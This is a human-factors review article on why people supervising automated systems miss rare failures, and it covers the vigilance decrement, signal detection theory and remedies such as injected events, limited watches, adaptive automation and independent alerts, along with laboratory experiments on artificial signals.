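# Keeping human supervisors of automated systems attentive: injected events, limited watches, adaptive automation and independent alerts

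## Why supervisors miss rare failures, and four ways to respond

A supervisor, in this sense, is anyone whose job is to watch an automated system or a stream of cases and act when something is wrong, such as a pilot with the autopilot on, an operator in a nuclear power plant, or a screener checking X-rayed luggage. The target event is the rare failure, threat or error that the supervisor is there to detect. Most watches pass without a target event, and supervisors miss some of those that occur. Employers, regulators and researchers have tried four main remedies: planting artificial events for the supervisor to find, limiting the length of watches, handing work back to the human at chosen times, and adding alarms that do not depend on the human noticing anything.

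In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they regard its human operators as unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they cannot automate, including catching the automation's failures. The operators have to keep watch through long uneventful periods, which people do badly, and take over in an emergency with skills that have faded from disuse. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, cite Bainbridge among a series of warnings against relying on people as monitors. The oldest of these warnings comes from research on wartime radar.

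### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines while an observer on board watched a radar screen for small blips. The observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. They still missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

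Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. There were 12 in every 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. In another condition, a telephone message after an hour urged participants to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference. Feedback on whether the supervisor had caught or missed an event could also reduce or remove the decline,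 according to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025).

Mackworth's finding is usually called the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer signals, or detect them more slowly, as time on watch goes on. Later work placed most of the loss nearer the start of the watch. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and put the average loss at about 10 percentage points, half of it within the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35. Those times are approximate, because few experimenters had measured how well participants could detect the signals before the watch began. Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes instead and fitted the curves by eye. Many of the studies also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which obscures the early period when detection falls fastest. Hemmerich and colleagues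 nevertheless find that most later research also shows a steep early drop, followed by a plateau or a gentler slope.

A count of detections alone is not enough to tell what has changed in the observer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, provides the terms needed to describe the change, and *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) defines them plainly. A hit is reporting a target event, a miss is failing to report one, and a false alarm is reporting a harmless case. The hit rate is the share of target events that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases reported.

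Both rates depend on two properties of the observer. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the observer can tell target events from harmless cases. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. A baggage screener who adopts a laxer criterion will stop more bags, and so will catch more weapons but also delay more innocent passengers, without getting any better at telling a gun from a hairdryer. To catch more weapons with no extra false alarms, the screener needs higher sensitivity.

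Either property could explain the decrement, and the first two studies to frame the question this way, both from 1963, disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers grow more cautious as a watch goes on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they grow less able to pick out the signal.

### Four causes of a missed event

Time on watch is only one reason a supervisor might miss something. Suppose a person sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, with orders to brake if the car does not. One afternoon the car fails to slow for someone crossing the road, and the supervisor reacts too late. A lone operator had the same job in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

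If the vigilance decrement is to blame, detection gets worse with time on watch. A driver who would have caught a failure five minutes into the drive misses it at minute forty, even while still looking at the road. A rest would restore much of the lost ability.

Prevalence is the share of inspected cases that contain a target event. When it is low, people report a smaller fraction of the targets that do appear, starting from the first minute. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds. On some trials, one disk was slightly larger than the rest, and the share of these trials varied from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, as happens when observers adopt a laxer criterion for reporting a target. By the same logic, the supervisor in the test vehicle sees the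 car braking late but waits a moment longer for proof, because it has braked late hundreds of times before and always stopped. Even the lowest prevalence tested, 2%, is far higher than a supervisor of a reliable machine encounters, so any estimate of the effect's size in that job is an extrapolation.

A supervisor might also be alert and able to recognise a failure, but miss it while looking at a phone. Automation complacency means checking a reliable automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) traces the first experimental evidence to a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, who gave people without pilot training a simulated flight. Participants who monitored the engine readings themselves detected over 70% of the malfunctions. When automation did the monitoring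 while participants steered and managed fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures. Participants who only had to supervise the automation showed no such drop. Complacency in that experiment came from competing tasks, which drew attention away from automation that seemed to be working.

Finally, the supervisor may have slept badly. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes fatigue caused by lost sleep from the passive fatigue of an understimulating task and the active fatigue of long mental effort. Passive and active fatigue build up during the watch, so they belong with the vigilance decrement. Fatigue from lost sleep would slow the person in the test vehicle from the first minute, and on other tasks that day, and a half-hour break would not remove it.

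These causes overlap in real cases. Gouraud and colleagues report an analysis of NASA's database of aviation incidents that found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. Accident investigators can seldom say which cause produced a particular miss. Experimenters can hold some causes steady while varying another, which is the main reason to consult laboratory work.

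### The decrement in a partly automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether people who monitor an automated car show the same decline as Mackworth's participants, who watched a pointer. They put 22 young adults in a driving simulator for 40 minutes. The simulated car steered and kept its speed without help, but it could not recognise vehicles stopped in an unsafe position at an intersection. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one of these vehicles, but not when they saw one that had stopped safely.

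Detection of the dangerous vehicles was 30% lower by the end of the session than at its start, and participants' reactions tended to slow, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Participants also described the monitoring as difficult and stressful, which does not fit the idea that they were lulled by having nothing to do.

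Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up by the same researchers, in which 60 drivers kept a similar 40-minute watch at varying levels of demand. Detection again fell, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. False alarms also fell, and the analysis suggested both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Drivers did worse throughout when they had to inspect a vehicle every two seconds instead of every four.

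Neither experiment included people who drove by hand, so neither could show that automation made the decline worse. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) later made that comparison in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* and found that vigilance declined more when the driving was automated.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the decrement

Critics have long suspected that much of the decrement comes from the way psychologists study it. Teichner complained that participants typically served for one or two sessions after very little practice, and he suspected that falling motivation explained part of the results. The tasks are also unusually simple, and complexity can change the outcome. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which observers monitored 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce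 a signal at any moment, and showed little or no decrement over several hours. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily for the whole session.

Cabrall et al. (2016) compared the classic research with published experiments on driver vigilance and found little overlap. The simulator studies are also somewhat artificial. In the 2019 follow-up, each stopped vehicle was visible in fog for about a third of a second, and roughly one in nineteen was dangerous. The supervisor of a real test vehicle has much longer to look at most things and may go for days without a hazard that the car fails to handle.

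Some evidence counters the objection that performance declines only in simple laboratory tasks. Mackworth began his laboratory work because radar observers in the field were missing submarines. Making a task more complex does not always help. When Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. Drivers' performance also declined on a simulated road, which is much closer to a real job than a blank clock face is.

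Measurements on real roads would do more to settle the matter than another simulator study, but the measuring tools may not be accurate there. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues studied drivers in four partially automated cars, partly because nobody had yet proved that the usual detection task measures vigilance accurately in such conditions.

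The decline with time on watch is real, but its size in any given job is unknown until someone measures it there. A job with no decline can still be unsafe. Adams's observers did not get worse over the hours, but they were far from perfect throughout.

### The four methods

An injected event is an artificial target event planted in real work for the supervisor to find. Some fields call it an artificial signal, a fictional threat or a seeded error. At airports, threat image projection (TIP) software inserts pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. The method is mainly a response to low prevalence, since the supervisor meets target events more often and has more reason to expect the next one. It can also supply feedback, which older papers call "knowledge of results", because whoever planted the event knows the right answer. In the test vehicle, the display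 might occasionally show a false obstacle for the supervisor to report. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can mislead the operator about the state of the system.

Limits on watches are meant to reduce the vigilance decrement. A watch period is the unbroken time one person spends monitoring before a rest or another task, and rotation moves people between monitoring and other duties on a schedule. For example, two operators in the test vehicle might change seats every half hour. Rotation does not change the prevalence of failures, and it helps with lost sleep only if the roster also allows enough time to sleep. Each change of seats also adds a handover, in which one person passes the task and its current state to another, and the person taking over may not yet know about the cyclist the car has been slow to recognise.

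Adaptive automation moves work between machine and human during operation when a stated trigger occurs, such as a set time, a drop in the supervisor's performance or a physical sign of inattention. For example, a test vehicle might return the steering to its supervisor for ten minutes in every hour. A fixed division of work, in which the human always steers and the machine always brakes, is not adaptive. The main aim is to reduce complacency, since a person who is steering has to look at the road. It may also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

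An independent alert warns the supervisor of a problem, or acts on it, whether or not the supervisor has noticed it. It can limit the harm from a miss even when the cause of the miss is unknown or misdiagnosed.

An event alert is a warning about the supervised process. For example, a separate sensor detects a pedestrian and sounds a buzzer or applies the brakes. An alert offers little protection if it has the same blind spots as the automation. Two checkers have correlated misses when they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

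An attention alert warns that the supervisor has stopped paying attention, whether or not there is a hazard on the road. It directly addresses complacency and drowsiness, but it does not help a driver who is watching the road and fails to recognise a hazard. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the device can measure attention. Cabrall and colleagues looked at the systems of seven carmakers from around 2017 and found that the most common measures came from steering, such as touch or force on the wheel. Only Cadillac's system used a camera facing the driver.

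Published surveys sort the remedies differently. Gawron's list includes raising operators' motivation, giving them a realistic estimate of how often signals occur, and training them to search in a fixed or a fully random pattern. Cabrall and colleagues propose six areas, including shortening the time spent under automation and rewarding attentive driving as a game would. Their first area is avoiding the monitoring role, which for a carmaker means skipping the level of automation that needs a human as backup. Fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended this, whereas around 70% or more suggested ways to support the supervisor's thinking. This is only weak evidence against removing the role, because people who study how to keep supervisors attentive have usually already accepted that there will be a supervisor. Injected events, limited watches, adaptive automation and alerts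 that only warn all keep a human supervisor, while a device that brakes without waiting for the driver partly removes the need for one.

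## What theory predicts for each method

Psychologists disagree about why people detect fewer failures as a watch goes on, and their explanations have different consequences for the four methods. Two of the best-known explanations lead to opposite predictions about the effect of giving a supervisor more to do. The case for injected events depends on whether the supervisor has become worse at recognising failures or only less willing to report them. Alarms and second checks can be assessed without a theory of attention, but the rarity of failures limits how much they can add.

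### Depleted resources, underload and opportunity cost

*Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012) describes resource theory as the dominant view among vigilance researchers. According to this theory, watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can replenish it. A rest should therefore restore detection, and extra work should make it decline faster. Injected events would bring no relief, because each one is another case to judge and report.

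Much of the evidence for resource theory is that people find monitoring hard. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at 20 parts a minute. Half of them pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged ones, a routine earlier researchers had devised to make people respond without thinking. Detection fell in both groups, and both rated the workload towards the top of the scale, far higher than other students rated sorting cards. People who had drifted into mindless responding should have reported less effort. However, high ratings do not prove that a resource had run out, since wanting to do something else can also make a task feel exhausting.

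Little happens on most watches, and underload theories hold that this monotony lets attention slip into automatic responding or daydreams. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on. If underload is the problem, anything that breaks the monotony should help, including an injected event or a period of manual work.

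Both theories predict that rest helps, so the success of a rest break doesn't favor either one. A break filled with another demanding task is more informative, because resource theory predicts that it should deplete the observer further, while underload theory predicts that it should relieve boredom. *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) found that such a task reduced the slowing of responses, as rest did. *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) found that accuracy held up after either kind of break. However, mind-wandering still increased, which underload theory does not predict, and the experiment had only 45 participants across three groups. Resource theorists interpret the evidence on interruptions differently, as the title of Helton and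 Russell's *Rest is best* (2015) indicates.

The opportunity cost model, which Kurzban and colleagues proposed, does not assume a supply of mental resources that runs out. *Feeling the force* explains the reasoning. Attention given to a task is not available for anything else, including daydreaming, which is pleasant and always possible. The feeling of effort reflects the value of what the person is giving up. If the reward for watching stays fixed, watching becomes less worthwhile over time, and people put in less effort. Harder work means giving up more at any moment because it leaves less room to daydream. Returning work to a supervisor would therefore help only if the work were interesting or rewarding enough to outweigh this added loss. An injected event would help if the supervisor were rewarded for catching it, even if only with credit from an employer.

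Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, report that the prospect of a reward eliminated the decrement in their laboratory's experiments. They also note that easier tasks sometimes produce larger decrements. Both findings are hard to explain by strict depletion. Other results support resource theory. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which people declined more on tasks that used both spatial and verbal memory than on tasks that used only one. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study in which rewards helped only briefly.

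Some researchers now place underload and overload at two ends of one scale, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under an intermediate load. Other researchers have not always replicated this result. If it holds, adaptive automation should return work to a supervisor who has too little to do and take it from one who has too much, so a fixed timetable would be a poor way to trigger these changes.

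### Whether supervisors see less or report less

A supervisor who reports fewer failures may still see them as clearly as before but have grown more cautious about reporting them. In Craig's explanation, which *The vigilance decrement* describes, people begin a watch expecting too many targets, then cut back until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this adjustment as a major contributor to the decline. On this account, the observer is learning how rare targets are, so a rest would not undo the learning, but injected events would because they make targets more common.

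Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether detections decline during a watch because observers adopt a stricter criterion or because they lose sensitivity. In the late 1970s Swets reviewed about 30 further studies and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained part of the decline, and often all of it. Parasuraman then found that sensitivity fell only when cases arrived quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues challenged that limit in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies, which found lower sensitivity at the end of the watch in a wide variety of tasks.

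Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity reduces hits and adds false alarms. Most vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for a drop to be visible. For example, if an observer with a d' of 2.5 raises the criterion from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations above the average harmless case, the hit rate drops from 31% to 16%. The expected number of false alarms in 400 harmless cases drops from about 0.5 to 0.1, so the experimenter will probably record zero both times. The standard calculation then wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity, because hits fell while recorded false alarms stayed the same.

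Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016 and tested it by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group they included other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed both the theory and the method, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson's group had ignored much of the earlier literature. Newer studies avoid the problem by varying signal strength. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the first of these found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later ones confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

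The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore better than the evidence for lost sensitivity. This favours injected events, but even a very lax criterion will not help a person detect a target during a lapse, when they are not attending to the display at all.

The table sets out what each explanation implies. Some entries are inferences from the theory, not predictions that its supporters have published.

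| Explanation | Rest | Injected events | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores detection | No benefit, and some extra drain | Steepens the decline |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Helps by breaking the monotony | Help if they are frequent enough to hold attention | Helps |
| Opportunity cost | Helps if the task seems more worthwhile afterwards | Help if catching one earns something | Helps only if the work repays the extra effort |
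| Shifting criterion | No effect unless expectations change | More hits and more false alarms | No direct effect |

### The ideal threshold and injected events

Signal detection theory makes it possible to put numbers on the criterion explanation. In the equal-variance model, every case gives the observer some amount of evidence. Harmless cases produce evidence that varies around zero in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Target events produce the same spread around a higher average, d'. An observer who wants the best average outcome reports a target when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target event as from a harmless case, where

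β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and p is the prevalence. Each cost is the difference between the wrong response and the right one. On the evidence scale, the corresponding cut-off is ln(β)/d' + d'/2.

An observer with a d' of 2.5 could classify about 89% of cases correctly if targets and harmless cases were equally common. If only 1 in 1,000 cases is a target, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 999 and the cut-off is 4.01. The average target event produces evidence of only 2.5, so even a fully alert observer making the best possible decisions under these assumptions catches about 6.5% of target events and raises about 0.03 false alarms per 1,000 cases.

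If the employer injects artificial targets into 2% of cases, the observer meets a target, real or artificial, in about 2.1% of cases, so β falls to about 47 and the cut-off to 2.79. The hit rate for real targets rises to about 39%, and false alarms rise to about 2.7 per 1,000 cases.

In this example, the injections cause roughly eight extra false alarms for each extra real target event caught. They are therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, before counting the time spent on the injected events. A missed bomb or pedestrian is easily that much worse. In principle, an employer could produce the same cut-off without injections by persuading the observer to treat a miss as about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

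The example assumes that injections leave sensitivity unchanged. If d' fell from 2.5 to 2.0 during the watch, the ideal hit rate with injections would fall from 39% to about 18%. The example also assumes that the observer cannot tell injected events from real ones. If injected images had a recognizable flaw, the observer could report those and keep the old cut-off for everything else. The hit rate for real events would then return to 6.5%.

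People don't necessarily follow the ideal rule, either. An observer with the same d' of 2.5 who followed Craig's matching rule would catch about 25% of real target events without injections and 56% with them. False alarms would rise from about 0.7 to 9 per 1,000 cases. Both rules predict that injections increase hits and false alarms. Experimenters can test this prediction, but neither rule gives a reliable forecast of the size of the effect in a particular job.

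### When two checkers miss the same cases

An independent alert is useful to the extent that it catches what the supervisor misses. Suppose the supervisor misses a share p₁ of target events and the alarm misses a share p₂. Write q₁ and q₂ for the shares they catch. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the supervisor misses 30%, the alarm misses 10% and the misses are independent, the two together miss 3%. At ρ = 0.3 they miss about 7%. A correlation like that could arise if a driver and a camera both see badly in fog.

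The supervisor may also come to rely on the alarm and miss more target events. If the supervisor's miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the joint miss rate doubles from 3% to 6%, even if the misses are independent. A correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 9%. It cannot exceed 10%, the alarm's own miss rate, because the pair misses an event only when both miss it. The pair still misses far fewer events than the unaided supervisor, but more than a designer would predict from testing the two separately.

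Adding a poor alarm can cause more events to be missed. A supervisor might miss 30% of target events when working alone. If adding an alarm that misses 60% of them doubles the supervisor's miss rate to 60%, the two together miss 36%, assuming their misses are independent.

### Why most alarms are false

If an alarm catches 90% of target events and wrongly sounds for 5% of harmless cases, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real when 1 case in 1,000 is a target event. In 100,000 cases, it will sound for 90 of the 100 target events and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so the supervisor will hear about 55 false alarms for each real one.

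The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real, assuming the hit rate stayed at 90%. Raising the alarm's threshold enough to achieve this would cut the hit rate to about 42%. Keeping the hit rate at 90% would require a sensor that separates target events from harmless cases much better.

False alarms can raise the joint miss rate above what the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the supervisor acts on every true alarm. Suppose that, after many false alarms, the supervisor dismisses half of the true alarms for events they had not already noticed. A supervisor and alarm that together should have missed 3% of events then miss 16.5%. A device that brakes without waiting for the driver avoids this problem, but each of its false alarms stops the car unnecessarily.

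In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to analyse people in this position, whom they called alerted monitors. An automated monitor watches the process and alerts the human, who makes a further judgement. The alert changes the prevalence of target events for the human. With the alarm described above, a target event is present in about 1 in 56 cases when the alarm sounds and about 1 in 9,500 when it is silent. An ideal supervisor should therefore require less evidence after an alarm and more during silence.

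For a supervisor with a d' of 2.5 and equal payoffs, this adjustment raises overall detection from 6.5% to about 33%. Nearly all the gain comes from target events that set off the alarm. The supervisor catches 36% of these, but under 1% of the target events that don't set it off. The supervisor's misses are now correlated with the alarm's, even though the two judge separate evidence, because the supervisor reasonably treats a silent alarm as a sign of safety.

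*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier work by Robinson and Sorkin suggesting that people shift their criterion toward the aid's verdict, but by less than they should. If so, they catch fewer of the events the alarm flags than an ideal supervisor would, and more of the events it misses.

### How a better checker can lead to weaker human skills

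So far this section has treated the supervisor's sensitivity as fixed, but over months or years it may fall through disuse, as Bainbridge warned. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that chooses how much practice and training to pay for. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

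In their model, evidence from independent sources adds up in units of d' squared:

d'² = baseline evidence + human skill + the checker's contribution

The baseline is what people can detect without special training. Skill fades by 15% each period unless practice or training renews it, and the checker is down a fifth of the time on average. The organisation minimises the combined cost of maintaining people's skill and of the errors they miss. Extra evidence has diminishing returns, so when a better checker is working, each unit of human skill prevents fewer additional errors. It is then rational for the organisation to pay for less skill.

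The table gives their results for three checkers, with false alarms held at 5%. The figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, not from measurements of real organisations.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
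| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, people catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. The modelled organisation foresees this loss of skill and bears the full harm of every missed error, so negligence does not explain the result. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%), but it misses more while the checker is down (41.3% against 23.0%). Its policy is therefore sensible if errors arrive at random but dangerous if they cluster during these interruptions, as they might if one software change both disabled the checker and introduced faults.

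The conclusion that a better tool leads to less skill depends on human and machine being substitutes. It need not hold for tools that make expert judgement more valuable. Gan and Gan also show that the effect can reverse when the limit on false alarms is very strict and the checker is weak. They cite a study in which doctors' unaided detection during colonoscopy fell after AI assistance was introduced, but accept that it cannot separate lost skill from other causes.

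Under the model, adaptive automation could help even without boredom or depletion, because regular manual work is one way to keep skill in reserve. In the simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and does not raise them for the other two.

Retraining after a failure comes too late to replace a reserve of skill. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to take effect, an organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs. The organisation can also accept more false alarms during the failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases initial detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6%.

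### Measuring what people can detect without help

An organisation cannot tell how much skill it has left from results that people achieve with the checker running. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people on new cases with and without it. Where natural errors are too rare, the testers plant known errors in cases that they have otherwise verified. They count false alarms as well as hits, since a person who rejected everything would appear to catch every error. They then calculate

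d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

People at the organisation with the intermediate checker, for example, detect 50.0% of errors alone and 91.1% with help, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their d' is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with help. The checker's contribution is the difference between the squares of these values, 6.25. The part due to skill is the square of the unaided d' minus the square of untrained people's d'. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, the organisation would need about 3.4 times its current skill.

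The testers should also score the checker alone on the same cases. If it improves people's scores by less than its own score would suggest, either its evidence overlaps with what they already know or they are using it badly, perhaps by deferring to it when they should not. Repeating the test on current work can also reveal that the checker has deteriorated.

A test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that do not estimates d' with a standard error of about 0.25. This is precise enough to show that the intermediate organisation falls far short of a 90% target, but not to detect one period's loss of skill. Using 400 error-free cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. A test of any size measures detection only of the kinds of error planted in it, so a reviewer who reliably finds sign errors may still miss a mistake that nobody thought to include.

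## Laboratory experiments on injected events

Signal detection theory predicts that injected events will raise hits and false alarms together. In a 1964 experiment by the psychologist R. T. Wilkinson, participants listened for an hour to short tones against white noise and had to tell 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second ones. They caught 40% of the eight real signals in the hour. When Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, with full feedback, participants caught 90% of the real signals.

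According to *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973), each participant did one session a day for five days. Three sessions had no artificial signals, and the other two used one of four versions of the treatment. Wilkinson's results for each version were as follows.

| Artificial signals | Feedback | Real signals caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Full | 90% |
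| 40, identical to the real ones | Reduced | 72% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | None | 47% |
| 40, unlike the real ones | Full | 62% |

Adding artificial signals made signals six times as common, but detection rose by only 7 percentage points without feedback, compared with 50 points with full feedback. An ideal observer with a d' of 2.5 who initially detected 40% of signals would have gained about 28 points from the same rise in prevalence. A different d' would change the comparison, but prevalence alone is a poor explanation of both results.

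Wilkinson did not test feedback without artificial signals, so these figures do not show the effect of feedback alone. This matters little to most employers, because they can give feedback mainly on planted events.

The unlike signals were 0.66-second tones, longer than anything else in the stream. There were as many of them as of the identical signals, also with full feedback, but they raised detection by less than half as much. Reece states that the unlike signals helped more, which Wilkinson's figures contradict. Participants also made more false alarms when there were artificial signals, which fits a laxer criterion for reporting a signal.

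### False signals that did not help

A year earlier, Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, had reported no benefit from false signals. They ran 14 experiments for the US Army at Fort Bliss, Texas, with about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 small red lamps, 13 inches across. The lamps lit one after another for about a tenth of a second, so that a single light seemed to jump around the ring 12 times a minute. A signal was a lamp that failed to light, and the trainee pressed a hand-held button when he noticed one. At 12 signals an hour, about one lamp in 1,200 failed.

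The false-signal experiment lasted 135 minutes without a break and compared four groups of 20 trainees. Two groups also had to respond to a light in the centre of the ring, which came on 12 times an hour for one group and 6 times for the other. A third group had to press the button 6 times an hour to stop a loud tone. The control group had only the real signals. Detection of real signals fell significantly during the session, and the groups did not differ significantly. If anything, the trainees with false signals did slightly worse.

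Individual scores varied so much that two groups had to differ by more than about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as Wilkinson found.

Wilkinson's weaker conditions explain much of the disagreement. The trainees could notice a bright light or a loud tone without inspecting the lamps, so catching one gave them no practice at the real task and no reason to think lamp failures more common. Even Wilkinson's unlike signals were tones in the same stream, which participants had to judge by length. The trainees also received no feedback and had at most one false signal for each real one, whereas Wilkinson used five. Each of these differences should shrink the effect. Wilkinson weakened only one feature at a time, so the figures do not show how much of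 the effect would remain with all three weakened together, but a result near zero would not be surprising.

Bergum and Lehr gave a similar explanation. Earlier experimenters had used false signals that people could not tell from real ones, or that were similar in intensity, while their own were several orders of magnitude brighter or came through a different sense. They had suspected beforehand that signals so unlike the real ones would not help. They also pointed out that, to an observer, a false signal indistinguishable from a real one is just another signal.

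Their feedback experiment is harder to reconcile with Wilkinson's. Sixty trainees watched the lamps for an hour, again with 12 real signals. For one group, an indicator glowed green after every hit and red after every miss. Another group received this information for a random half of the signals, and the control group received none. Trainees with full feedback did best and those with none did worst, but the differences were not significant, and performance declined overall. The groups also did not differ significantly in a further 90 minutes without feedback.

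Each trainee had only four signals to catch in each 20 minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Trainees also received little feedback, at most 12 messages an hour. Wilkinson's artificial signals added 40 occasions for feedback. Feedback had better results in an experiment by Wiener, cited by Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007) in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*. People monitoring a visual display detected more signals the more feedback they received, although false alarms were highest with partial feedback.

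A small experiment in Reece's thesis suggests that artificial signals can help without feedback if people have to look closely to recognise them. Thirty students watched lines flash on a screen for an hour and pressed a button when a line was 3.1 cm long instead of 3 cm (3.2 cm for a few students who could not see the difference). Four real signals appeared in each quarter of the hour. For ten students, Reece added three artificial signals in the third quarter and five in the last. These lines were slightly longer than the real signal, and students had to recognise them and not press the button.

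Detection fell significantly among students who saw only the four real signals per quarter. It did not fall significantly among those who also saw artificial signals, or in a group for whom Reece added real signals instead. The criterion rose steadily in the group whose detection fell and levelled off in the other two, while d' changed little, as the criterion explanation predicts. Eight artificial signals were enough to produce this pattern. However, Reece tested each group for a decline separately and did not test whether the declines differed, and each percentage in the group without added signals was based on 40 chances to detect a signal. The number of artificial signals may also matter. Reece cites an experiment by Budin in which a few dummy signals steadied performance but many made the decline worse.

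### Injected targets on sonar displays

Sonar work is closer to real supervision because operators search for faint, unpredictable targets and usually never learn what they missed. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments that combined injected targets with feedback. Participants watched a visual display for passive sonar targets, the noise that vessels give off. The main measure was how long a target was present before they reported it. Injection with feedback shortened this time markedly in all four experiments, and the advantage generally grew during the watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system.

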